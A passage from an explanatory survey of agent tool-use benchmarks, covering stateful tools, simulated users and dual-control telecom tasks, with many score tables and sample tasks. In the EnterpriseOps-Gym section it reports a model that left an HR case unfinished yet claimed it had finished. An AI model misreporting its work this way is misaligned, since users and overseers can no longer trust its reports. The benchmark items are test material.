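| Kimi K2 Instruct | 59.1 | 50.6 | 66.5 | 29.0 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 28.1 | 75.5 | 45.8 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7 | 47.9 | 21.5 | 26.7 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 76.4 |

The scores of these six models differ by about 7 points on the non-live single-turn items, but by 40 points on the multi-turn conversations and 61 on web search. Qwen3-32B has the highest single-turn scores in the table but the lowest overall score. Memory is difficult for all six models.

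GPT-5.2's multi-turn score of 28.1% looks surprisingly low compared with its web search score, and is even lower than the 34.5% of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Liu and Han's results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this is partly because GPT-5.2 tends to ask questions or stop, which lowers its score in scripted conversations, but nobody has run the same analysis on GPT-5.2.

More recent models still fail many of the multi-turn tasks. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs from November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9% across the four variants and Llama-xLAM-2-8B 70.1%. Training aimed at the benchmark can produce higher scores. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B partly on BFCL's reference solutions and raised its accuracy on a validation set from 11.25% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.25% on the same set. This training is unlikely to have made a 7-billion-parameter model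 a better general agent than Claude Opus 4.5, so a developer should check whether a model with a high multi-turn score was trained on BFCL's own tasks.

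## Tools that change and depend on stored state

Many tools, such as a unit converter, give the same answer whatever the agent did before. Others, such as one that adds a reminder to a phone, change stored data but work at any time. A third kind works only when the stored state meets certain conditions. For example, the engine of BFCL's simulated car won't start while a door is unlocked. Benchmarks differ in which of these kinds they include, and each kind makes new mistakes possible.

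| Level | Example | Mistakes that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| No state | Convert 60 gallons to litres | Choosing the wrong tool or the wrong arguments |
| Changes state | Add a reminder | Changing the wrong record, or making the same change twice |
| Depends on state that another tool sets | Send a text message, which needs cellular service | Giving up at the error, or fixing the cause in the wrong order |

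Lu and colleagues point out that API-Bank, ToolTalk and τ-bench have tools that change the world state, but that none studies what happens when one tool depends on a change made by another. Such a dependency is harder to spot than a missing piece of data. API-Bank's `AddReminder` has an argument for the user's access code, so the agent can see from the description that it needs a code first. ToolSandbox's `send_message(phone_number, content)` has no argument for cellular service, so the agent has to know that texting requires it or find out from an error.

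### A text message that won't send

ToolSandbox, Apple's benchmark from 2024, simulates a phone with 34 tools in 11 areas, such as contacts, messages, reminders, maps and weather. 44% of the tools are stateful, and 192 of the 1,032 scenarios have a state dependency. Those 192 scenarios seem to be 24 tasks in eight versions each, because ToolSandbox presents its tools in eight ways, for example with extra tools or with less informative names, and the number of scenarios in every category is a multiple of eight.

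Most of the dependencies involve four phone settings. Sending a message requires cellular service, looking up a share price requires Wi-Fi, and finding the phone's position requires the location service. None of these three can be turned on while the phone is in low-battery mode, so one dependency can be nested inside another.

Suppose a user wants to text a friend, but cellular service is off and low-battery mode is on. Once the agent has the friend's number, a good run goes like this.

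| Agent's call | Result | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Send the message | Error: no cellular service | Turn on cellular service, send the message |
| Turn on cellular service | Error: low-battery mode is on | Turn off low-battery mode, turn on cellular service, send the message |
| Turn off low-battery mode | Done | Turn on cellular service, send the message |
| Turn on cellular service | Done | Send the message |
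| Send the message | Done | Nothing |

The agent has to keep track of two failed calls and repeat them in reverse order. Lu and colleagues compare this to a call stack, the list of unfinished functions that a running program keeps. If the agent tries to send the message again right after turning off low-battery mode, it gets the first error again. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in a task that needed the phone's position. It lost track of the location service while dealing with low-battery mode, then requested the position with the service still off, so the request failed.

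The error messages include the cause of the failure, so an agent that can read them has a fair chance of fixing the problem. Some open models of the time couldn't read tool results, including Gorilla-OpenFunctions-v2, which scored 0.0 out of 100 on state dependencies, and Command R, which scored 3.1.

The agent may also need permission to turn off low-battery mode, because the user asked for a text message and said nothing about the battery. ToolSandbox's simulated user has instructions to allow such changes. A real owner may have turned the mode on for a reason, so an agent on a real phone might do better to ask first.

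### Why some larger models did worse

Lu and colleagues score each run from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches a list of events that should happen, so the scores below are not the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model (2024) | All scenarios | State dependency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 69.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 84.5 |

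Claude 3 Opus was five points ahead of the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet over all scenarios but ten points behind it on state dependencies, where GPT-4 also trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 13 points. Lu and colleagues attribute both deficits to parallel calls, meaning several calls sent in one reply. This saves time if the calls are independent, like checking the weather in two cities. In one sample run, GPT-4 tried to look up a holiday and got an error because Wi-Fi was off. It then sent two calls together, one to turn on Wi-Fi and one to repeat the lookup, although the lookup could only work after Wi-Fi was on.

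When ToolSandbox detects that two parallel calls depend on each other, it always makes the race go against the agent. On a real phone, GPT-4's pair of calls might sometimes succeed by luck, so the rule probably exaggerates how often the habit does harm. The rule is still reasonable for a test, because a developer wouldn't want an agent whose success depends on timing. These scores may rest on only 24 distinct tasks, so the exact size of the gaps deserves little weight. GPT-4o's score shows that a strong model could do well on these tasks.

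It is less clear whether newer models still have the problem. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents to recover from failures, tested several models on 200 ToolSandbox tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.0, and GPT-5.2 scored 73.3, only four points more than the small open model Qwen3-8B. These are overall scores, so GPT-5.2 may have lost points on state dependencies or on something else, such as tasks with a missing tool. Comparing these scores with those from 2024 is also risky, because *Agent-Reflex* used fewer tasks and presented the tools differently.

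*EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' independent version of a benchmark for office work, includes a more encouraging sample run. Claude Opus 4.8 had to prepare a shared folder for two auditors, put four documents in it, and update two IT incidents. It made 12 calls in four turns. At the same time, it created the folder, looked up the incidents and searched for an old file. It added the documents only after the folder existed, and gave the auditors access last. Parallel calls should work this way, though one run can't show how often the model gets it right.

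### Starting every run from the same state

If one agent cancels Petra Lind's kettle order, the next agent will find it already cancelled and face a different task. A test with stateful tools therefore needs three things that a test of single calls can do without. *Seeding* fills the databases with the right starting data, *isolation* prevents simultaneous runs from changing each other's data, and a *reset* removes whatever the last run left behind.

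Simulated tools make stored state fairly easy to set up and track. ToolSandbox keeps the phone's data in small databases inside the test program, starts each scenario from a defined state, and saves a snapshot at every turn. But it isn't fully repeatable, because its weather tool and some others rely on outside web services. Lu and colleagues suggest storing those services' responses, as StableToolBench does.

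Real services make stored state much harder to set up and restore. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) gives Gmail as an example. A realistic inbox contains hundreds of emails from different people, so everyone running the benchmark would have to register hundreds of Google accounts to create one, and then restore the inbox before every run. Earlier benchmarks avoided this by either letting agents only read data or replacing the service with a much simpler imitation.

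Toolathlon, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has agents work with some real online services, such as Google Sheets and Notion. Where a task needs many accounts or a lot of prepared data, the benchmark uses open-source software instead. For example, Poste.io replaces Gmail, and the shop software WooCommerce replaces Shopify. This software runs in containers, which are closed-off environments on the tester's own computer, so a script can create dozens of accounts and fill them with data.

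Of the 108 tasks, 72 start from a prepared state, and a script clears the old data and loads the new before each run. Every task runs in its own container. Running all 108 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten at a time, took about 70 minutes. Containers don't protect data stored outside them, so two runs that share a Google account could still overwrite each other's data unless each has its own space in the account.

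Building one Toolathlon task took a graduate student four to six hours on average, and each round of checking took about five more. Some correct answers change over time, such as a list of Nvidia's shareholders or a train timetable, so the grader looks them up when the test runs. Developers who don't want to set up the accounts themselves can send their model to an official evaluation service, according to EvalScope's *Toolathlon Official Service Wrapper*.

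### Toolathlon: many real applications

Toolathlon covers 32 applications with 604 tools, from calendars and email to online shops and company databases. Most of the tools use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to software. The agent gets one request and then works alone, with no simulated user.

In one task, a teacher asks the agent to mark a programming assignment. The agent has to find the students' emails, download the attached Python files, run each one, and enter a mark of 10 or 0 in Canvas, the course software. Some students have submitted more than once, and only the latest version counts. Much of the difficulty comes from the starting data. Almost the same request would be easier if the inbox held only one email per student.

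Many requests are also deliberately vague, with the missing details stored in the applications. One is to update a list of job candidates from their CVs, but it doesn't give the format, so the agent has to copy the style of the existing entries. The agent also has to find out which positions are still open.

A script written for each Toolathlon task checks the final state. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, completing 38.6% of tasks and using about 20 turns per task. GPT-5 completed 30.6%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, completed 20.1%. All three are now well behind the strongest models, so these scores are a poor guide to how current agents perform. EvalScope also lists a set called Toolathlon-Verified, so newer scores may refer to a different set of tasks.

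### EnterpriseOps-Gym: one large simulated office

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and simulates everything. The benchmark, from the software company ServiceNow, has 1,150 tasks and 512 tools in eight areas, including customer service, human resources, IT support and email. The data fill 164 linked tables. A support case, for example, refers to a customer in one table and a product in another, so the agent often has to look up several records before it can change one. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the database.

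Human annotators, with specialists for the technical areas, wrote a plan for each task, carried it out in the simulated office, and wrote database queries to check the final state. Their solutions take nine steps on average and up to 34. Each task has about five checks on average, covering the goal, the company's rules and unwanted side effects. The agent must pass all of them. In the main test, the agent gets only the tools that the task needs. Choosing the right tools doesn't seem to be the hard part, since adding up to 15 similar but unnecessary tools didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's score.

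Claude Opus 4.5 did best in March 2026 with 37.4%. Artificial Analysis began running its own version in July, with 1,117 tasks and a different agent program, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5 leads the live leaderboard, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, with 51.1%. Gemini 3.7 Flash has 50.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 50.1%. The leaderboard already includes GPT-6.2.

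At the July launch, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks and 51% of whole tasks. If its failures were spread at random across tasks with about five checks each, it would complete around 30% of them. Its failed checks therefore tend to be concentrated in the same tasks. This could happen because an early mistake often spoils several later results, or because some tasks are much harder than others.

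Of the 1,150 tasks, 30 are deliberately impossible because a tool is missing, a rule forbids the request or a necessary resource is unavailable. Malay and colleagues score these separately. The agent passes if it declines and leaves no side effects in the database. The best model did this only 53.9% of the time. A test that looked only at the agent's reply would miss any changes it made to the company's records before refusing.

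### Mistakes that cause no error

When an agent overlooks a dependency in ToolSandbox, its next call fails with an error message that states the reason. In EnterpriseOps-Gym's longer chains, a wrong call can run without an error, and the agent carries on.

In one IT support task, a worker named Kenji Tanaka has fixed incident INC0000004, a problem with a secure network connection. He wants to draft a help article and link it to the incident. Two companies in the database use the same incident number, and the lookup returns the wrong company's record. The record is valid, so the only warning is that its details don't fit the request: the incident is still open, describes a different fault and belongs to someone else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked the article to it anyway. The model also left the article's status at the tool's default, "published", although Tanaka had asked for a draft and the rules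 required one.

Other failures occur when one change requires another. In a customer service task, a Claude Sonnet model found that the right help article had been retired, so it republished the article, created a missing support group and assigned the case to the right person. Under the company's rules, linking an article to a case also requires setting the case to "pending". The model left it as "new", so it failed the task despite passing four of five checks.

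In the last turn of the same run, the model made two parallel calls, one adding the employee to the support group and the other assigning her the case. The second call depended on the first, because the rules allow only group members to take a case. EnterpriseOps-Gym's checks accepted the result, but ToolSandbox, which penalises this habit, might have treated the calls as a race and made one fail. Whether a benchmark reveals careless parallel calls therefore depends partly on how its tools handle them.

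In one HR task, an administrator asks the agent to "wrap up" an employee's case and add a survey. The agent has to work out that closing the case requires deactivating two open tasks, approving the case and changing its status. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up all the right records and created the survey. It then changed the wrong fields in one of the tasks, never closed the case, and reported that it had finished.

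Some changes don't appear in a tool's reply at all. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in a simulated company where one change can set off others automatically. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is the agent's action and *s*<sub>t+1</sub> the resulting state, the agent normally sees only the tool's response,

*o*<sub>t</sub> = Resp(*a*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t+1</sub>).

In a second setting, the agent also gets Δ<sub>t</sub>, an audit record of what changed. The first setting, without this record, is closer to ordinary tool use and makes the effects of an action hard to predict. An agent can guess from everyday knowledge that a text message needs a signal, but not which records a particular company's software updates when a case changes status.

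### How much the length of a task matters

Malay and colleagues found that longer tasks are harder. The commercial models averaged about 35% on tasks that take an expert four steps and just under 20% on tasks that take 16. They attribute this to accumulating errors, which only partly explains the results. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 35% over four steps would mean about 77% per step, and an agent would complete only 1.5% of 16-step tasks. The actual decline is much smaller, so much of the difficulty must already be present in the short tasks.

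Toolathlon's results also suggest that task length isn't the main problem. Li and colleagues divided its tasks into three groups by the average number of turns models took. The longest tasks were about as hard as the middle group, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on the longest tasks than on the middle group. Li and colleagues suspect that agents often stop too early, before they have looked at enough of the data. Models with more execution errors didn't have clearly lower overall scores. An agent can also learn from an error how a tool works.

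To find out whether agents fail at planning or at carrying out a plan, Malay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 human-written plans for the tasks. They also tried a set-up in which the model wrote a plan, split it into parts and gave each part to a separate agent.

| Set-up | Customer service | IT support | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Model's own plan | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
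| Model's own plan, divided among several agents | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Human plan | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

Malay and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is planning rather than tool use. The human-written plans clearly help a lot, but they also cover which company rules apply and why the steps have to come in a certain order, so the gain isn't due to planning alone. Even with a correct plan, the model failed two thirds of the IT support tasks. Dividing the work among several agents cancelled the whole benefit of the model's own plan in customer service and HR, and about half of it in IT support. Malay and colleagues think this is because each step depends so heavily on the state left by earlier steps.

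## Simulated users and what dialogue adds

An agent in Toolathlon can look up everything it needs in the applications, but only Petra Lind knows which order she wants to cancel. To test whether the agent asks her, a benchmark needs someone to answer. This is usually a simulated user, because testing with real people is slow and expensive.

### How a language model plays a customer

τ-bench, from the AI company Sierra, has 50 airline tasks as well as the 115 retail ones. GPT-4 plays the customer and works from a hidden instruction. In one retail task, it is the customer mei_kovacs_8020, with the zip code 28236, who wants to exchange a water bottle for a bigger one and a desk lamp for a less bright one. For the lamp, she prefers an AC adapter to a battery and a battery to USB. If the agent asks for confirmation, she wants to exchange only the lamp. Some instructions add a mood or a manner,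 such as being in debt, sad and "very brief".

The simulated customer writes first. After each message from the agent, the test program has GPT-4 write the customer's reply from the instruction and the whole conversation so far. GPT-4 writes a stop marker to signal that the customer is finished. The marker ends the run and starts the grading. The program also ends any run after 30 actions by the agent, counting both tool calls and messages.

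| Information | Simulated customer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Yes | No |
| Messages between the two | Yes | Yes |
| Policy document | No | Yes |
| Tool calls and their results | No | Yes |
| Expected final database | No | No |

Yao and colleagues print a full run of the Mei Kovacs task, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent asked for an email address, which the instruction doesn't contain, so the simulated customer made one up from the customer ID and the lookup failed. The customer then gave a name and zip code, which worked. Later the agent offered two lamps with AC adapters, one with low brightness and one with medium. Mei's old lamp was already medium, so only the low one fitted her request, but the simulated customer chose the medium one. The agent listed the old and new lamps side by side, both as "medium", and asked for confirmation. The customer confirmed, and the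 run failed.

Yao and colleagues count this as the agent's error, arguing that real customers also approve things without checking and that the agent has to cope with them. The agent shouldn't have offered a lamp that was no dimmer than the old one, but the customer also picked the wrong lamp with the details in plain view. In samples of 50 failed airline runs, Yao and colleagues blamed the simulated customer for only 2% to 4% of the failures. The lamp case suggests that such a count depends a lot on how the person counting assigns blame when both sides make mistakes.

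Having the customer model reason before each reply, or check and revise its replies, did not clearly reduce the share of failures attributed to it, though the agent's success rate ranged from 30.0% to 40.6% depending on the method.

### One instruction, one outcome

τ-bench's grader compares the final database with a single correct version, so each hidden instruction must lead to only one result. Suppose an instruction doesn't mention how the customer wants to receive a refund. The simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. The agent could do everything right both times and still fail once.

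Instructions therefore include fallback choices. In another retail task, Yusuf Rossi wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a coloured backlight. The shop has none in stock, so his instruction includes the fallback of choosing one with no backlight. However the conversation goes, a correct agent should exchange his old keyboard for the same new model.

To find remaining gaps, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran the task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversation and corrected the wording until they saw no ambiguity. They later ran every retail task at least 40 times and inspected those with little or no success. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions, which they then fixed. They acknowledge that polishing the instructions with one agent may have introduced some bias.

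The method also limits which customers the test can include. It can't include a customer who would be equally happy with either of two keyboards, because there would then be two correct databases instead of one.

### Keeping the simulated user in its role

ToolSandbox has GPT-4o play the phone's owner. At first, Lu and colleagues gave it only general instructions and a goal, and found two kinds of mistake. One was hallucination, in which the simulated user made up facts. In one example, its goal was to get the next reminder postponed to 5 pm the following day. When the agent asked for more detail, the simulated user said the reminder was about a doctor's appointment, though nothing in its prompt supported this. The other kind of mistake was failure to follow instructions, as when the simulated user started acting as the assistant.

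Lu and colleagues added two things to the prompt. The first, a *knowledge boundary*, lists what the user knows and doesn't know, including part of the expected result. In the reminder task, it includes the reminder's real text, about buying a bathing dress, with an instruction not to reveal it. The user can then recognise whether the agent has found the right reminder, and knows it has no other details to offer. The second is a set of example dialogues, hidden from the agent, in which the user gives answers like "I don't have more info".

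They then annotated 1,032 runs to find out how often the user went wrong with each version of the prompt.

| User's prompt | Hallucination | Failure to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 12.4% | 6.20% |
| With knowledge boundary | 7.75% | 3.88% |
| With knowledge boundary and example dialogues | 6.97% | 0.77% |

The knowledge boundary accounted for most of the drop in hallucination, while the examples did more to keep the simulated user in its role. With the full prompt, the user still made mistakes in about one run in 13. In further tests, its total error rate was close to 8% whether the agent was GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The simulated user therefore probably didn't favour any of these agents much, but its mistakes could still have distorted all their scores.

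The prompt also calls the agent "User B", because GPT-4o had trouble with the reversed roles when the other party was called an assistant. The simulated user has one tool, `end_conversation`, which it should call when the agent has finished the task or has failed five times. Lu and colleagues found that it ended conversations noticeably better with this tool.

Newer benchmarks have similar designs. The simulated user in *T1-Bench* has a persona, a profile with details such as a name and payment method, a goal, and instructions not to behave like an assistant. It must also request only what the tools can handle. This prevents runs that no agent could complete, but it also excludes requests for things the company doesn't offer, which are common in real customer service.

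### What the agent has to do in a conversation

A conversation can test whether an agent asks for missing facts, gets confirmation before acting, refuses what the policy forbids, and follows a request that changes along the way. τ-bench's policy documents require several of these. In the retail domain, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. It must describe any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it. It may transfer the customer to a human only if it cannot handle the request.

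The airline has 13 tools, with data on 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and its rules are more complicated. For example, the number of free bags depends on both the cabin and the customer's membership tier. In one task, Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. She has a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow the agent to change. But customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours, and she booked 21 hours ago. The agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel the reservation and book a new flight. The cancellation tool doesn't check the 24-hour rule, so the agent has to apply it.

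To test how much agents relied on the policy, Yao and colleagues removed it from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1.2 percentage points on the airline tasks. It had solved only 10.8% of them with the policy, so it probably couldn't apply the rules even when it had them.

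A skipped confirmation usually leaves no trace in the final database. It does in the Mei Kovacs task, because Mei drops the water bottle from the exchange when the agent asks her to confirm. An agent that exchanges both items without asking leaves the wrong database and fails. This setup is a little artificial, but it lets a simple database comparison catch the skipped question. ToolSandbox doesn't test compulsory confirmation, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation.

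The order in which a customer mentions things can matter too. Yusuf Rossi also wants to exchange a thermostat from the same order. The policy allows one exchange per order, so the agent should collect all the items first. Yusuf opened by asking about "a couple of exchanges" and then described the keyboard. GPT-4o found a suitable one, got his approval and exchanged it. When he brought up the thermostat, the tool returned an error because the first exchange had changed the order's status. Each call was reasonable by itself, and the agent would have been less likely to make this mistake if Yusuf had asked for both exchanges in one request.

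Yao and colleagues set aside the four faulty instructions and sorted GPT-4o's other 36 retail failures. In just over half, the agent used a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. A quarter were wrong decisions like the early keyboard exchange, and in the remaining 19% the agent did only part of what the customer needed.

### Comparing one message with several

In 584 of Lu and colleagues' scenarios, the user's first message contains everything the agent needs. In another 224, the user starts with an incomplete or ambiguous request, such as "Create a reminder", and the agent has to ask for the rest.

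| Model (2024) | Single user turn | Multiple user turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.8 | 66.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.3 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.1 | 37.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26 points lower on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored about the same on both. But the two groups of tasks differ in more than the number of turns, so the gaps don't measure the effect of conversation alone. Part of Gemini's gap may come from tasks that need several tool calls, since it scored 82.6 on tasks with one call and 49.8 on those with more.

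*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on six kinds of task, giving them the same instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 30% to 40% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time and models had to start before they had all of them. The drop was about as large for strong models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as for small ones. There was no similar drop when all the pieces came in one message, so missing information can't explain the result.

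### AppWorld-UL: tasks that require a question

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tool use. It builds on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated everyday apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify, and about 475 functions. AppWorld's original tasks give the agent everything it needs. Chen and colleagues altered them by hand so that the agent has to consult the user, and each alteration took about six hours.

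- **Missing information.** A user wants to attach a workout-related note to an email, but there are two such notes.
- **Impossible requests.** A user wants to order a friend's shopping with a gift card message, which no function can add. When the agent explains this, the user decides to place the order personally and asks the agent to request the money from the friend instead.
- **Confirmation.** A user is buying things for a forgetful brother and wants the agent to check back if the money he sent doesn't match the total. In tasks like this one, the request states when to check, so the agent has to notice the condition but doesn't have to judge which actions are risky.

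One of these complications appears in 306 tasks, and another 210 tasks combine two or three. In one of the combined tasks, the user wants to return recent purchases but doesn't say which. When the agent asks, the user says the last 32 orders, which is more than the account contains, and then corrects this to four. The agent must also ask separately about two gift-wrapped items, and the user keeps one of them.

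The simulated user has a short list of questions and answers containing exactly the information the agent lacks. The user model matches each message from the agent to a question on the list, then gives that answer in its own words. If nothing matches, it tells the agent to find out or decide for itself. The matches also let the program check whether the agent asked every necessary question. To pass a task, the agent must have asked them all and left the apps in the right state. Extra questions don't count against it.

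| Model | Missing information | Impossible requests | Confirmation | Combined | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 61.8% | 58.8% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |

The conference abstract of *AppWorld-UL* describes an earlier version with only the 306 simpler tasks, of which GPT-5 solved 38.2%. The scores in the table come from agents that write Python code to call the tools. With ordinary tool calls, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 27.3% of all tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 24.2%, so how an agent calls tools can matter as much as how well it talks to the user.

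To isolate the effect of the conversation, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the same tasks with all the user's answers in the prompt from the start. Its success rate rose from 41.8% to 78.1%, close to the 85.3% it achieved on the original AppWorld tasks. When the simulated user refused to answer anything, the rate was 12.8%. The 36-point rise may be slightly exaggerated, because an agent that guesses correctly without asking fails the normal test but passes the other two, but lucky guesses could hardly account for a gap that large. GPT-5.5 can do most of these tasks once it has the facts, and its main difficulty is getting them from the user and using them.

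Agents were worst at noticing that something was missing. The models asked 72% to 81% of the necessary questions when a request was impossible, but only 43% to 62% when it was ambiguous. An impossible request often produces an error or an empty search result, which prompts the agent to ask. But when there are two workout notes, the agent can attach either one without getting an error. Other agents noticed a problem but made up the missing information. Some asked and got a useful answer, then forgot an earlier part of the request. Others asked several questions at once and mixed up the answers.

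The restricted user seems to work well. Chen and colleagues found only 4 wrong replies among 312. But GPT-5.5's score varied between 39.2% and 44.5% depending on which model played the user, so a difference of two or three points between agents is weak evidence that one is better.

### Less helpful users

Most of these simulated users are polite and patient, and they answer when asked. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested agents on τ-bench with four less cooperative kinds of user. Some requested services that didn't exist, and some chatted about unrelated topics and complained if the agent ignored them. Others became angry at delays, and others wrote fragments like "Book train, 2" or sent messages before finishing them. Agents did markedly worse with these users. The agents also transferred the conversation to a human so often that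 Shim and colleagues removed the eight tasks in which a transfer was the right answer, since an agent could have passed those just by giving up.

A difficult user might forget to mention part of the task, which would make a failure hard to blame on the agent. Shim and colleagues therefore added a second model that tracks which facts the user has passed on and makes sure the user gives the rest before the conversation ends. This could help with ordinary simulated users too. In one τ-bench task, Mei Patel wants to correct her address on all her orders. In the run that Yao and colleagues print, the simulated customer asked to correct the address on her account and on one order, but never mentioned the other order. The agent had seen the same wrong address on both orders and could have pointed this out, but it had no clear request to fix the second one.

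Other designs make the user's wishes harder to work out. In *UserBench* (2025), simulated users start with a vague request and reveal their preferences gradually, often through hints. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) model users who spread their intentions over several messages and switch between tasks, clarifications and small talk. None of the 57 models they tested scored above 15%, which they attribute mainly to how the users behave and less to the complexity of the tasks. Any simulated user may be unrealistic, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were unreliable stand-ins for people on τ-bench's retail tasks.

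## Simulated users with tools of their own

The customers in τ-bench can only talk. τ²-bench, from June 2025, tests dual control, where the user has tools too. Its new domain is a phone company's support line.

The agent works on the company's records with 13 tools. It can look up customers, lines and bills, and it can enable roaming on a line, add data to a plan or lift a suspension. The simulated user has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading its status and half for changing it. Only the user can switch off airplane mode, reinsert the SIM card or restart the phone.

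Some problems require both the agent and the user to act. A customer abroad gets mobile data only if the agent has enabled roaming on the line and the customer has switched it on in the phone. Restoring a line suspended for an overdue bill takes more turns. The agent sends a payment request, the user accepts it and pays, the agent checks the payment and lifts the suspension, and the user restarts the phone. These state dependencies are like those in ToolSandbox, except that here the agent controls only some of the steps.

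### Two players and one world state

Barres and colleagues describe the set-up as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). This model has several decision-makers instead of the usual one. Each acts on its own observations, and they share one reward for the joint result.

| | Agent | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Its part of the world state | Customers, lines, plans and bills | The phone's settings and connection |
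| Its actions | Call a company tool, or write to the user | Call a phone tool, or write to the agent |
| Its observations | Results of its own calls, and the user's messages | Results of its own calls, and the agent's messages |

The full state *s* consists of both databases and the history of everything the two have done. They take turns. Each action *a* leads to a new state *s′* and an observation *o* for one of them:

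*T*(*s*, *a*) = (*s′*, *o*).

If the user calls `toggle_airplane_mode()`, the phone's setting changes and the user sees the new status. The agent sees nothing until the user writes a message. The reward *R*(*s*) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the state. In this domain, it depends on whether the phone works at the end.

Only the agent is being tested. A prompt fixes how the simulated user behaves, so for the agent the user is still part of the environment, as in τ-bench. Barres and colleagues keep the user dependent on the agent because a capable language model with 30 phone tools might otherwise repair the phone by itself. The user may call a tool only when the agent has asked for it, must decline if the agent asks for several actions at once, and must base its answers on what the tool returned. The last rule leaves the user less room to invent facts than in τ-bench, where the simulated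 customer Mei Kovacs made up an email address.

### Building tasks from small faults

Yao and colleagues wrote and corrected τ-bench's tasks one by one. For telecom, a program assembles the tasks from small faults, each of which has three kinds of function:

- **Initialization functions** create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- **Solution functions** are the tool calls that repair it. They must be tools that the agent or the user has.
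- **Assertion functions** check the final state, for example whether the phone has service.

The faults fall into 15 groups. Faults in the same group are alternatives or exclude each other, so the program picks at most one from each group and joins their functions. Even ten groups with only one fault each would give 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 possible tasks. The actual groups, applied to three kinds of complaint, yield 2,285.

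The program checks every task automatically by creating the faults, running the solution and confirming that all the assertions hold. It also confirms that the problem persists until the whole solution has run, so an agent can't pass by repairing only some of the faults. These checks guarantee that each task has a solution, which is hard to guarantee for handwritten tasks, but not that the user's instructions are clear or that the support manual covers every fault well.

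The benchmark uses 114 of the 2,285 tasks, chosen to balance the complaints and the number of faults, which ranges from two to nine.

| Complaint | Tasks | Average number of actions in the solution | Most actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Mobile data missing or slow | 36 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Picture messages don't send | 49 | 6.0 | 12 |

One problem a customer reports can cause another. Picture messages need mobile data, which needs service, so an agent helping a customer who can't send a photo may first have to fix the signal.

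### A phone with two faults

In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for several hours. The program has turned on airplane mode and unseated the SIM card. The solution is to call `toggle_airplane_mode()` and `reseat_sim_card()`, both the user's tools, and the assertion checks that the phone's service status is "connected".

In Barres and colleagues' sample run, the agent asks for identification and looks up the customer. Otherwise, it only makes requests to the user.

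| The agent asks the user to | The phone shows | The user reports |
|---|---|---|
| Check airplane mode and the signal | Airplane mode on, SIM invalid, no signal | Airplane mode on, no signal |
| Turn airplane mode off | Airplane mode off, no signal | Still no signal |
| Check the SIM card | SIM invalid or not recognized | SIM invalid or not recognized |
| Take the SIM card out and reinsert it | Full signal, 5G | Full signal, problem solved |

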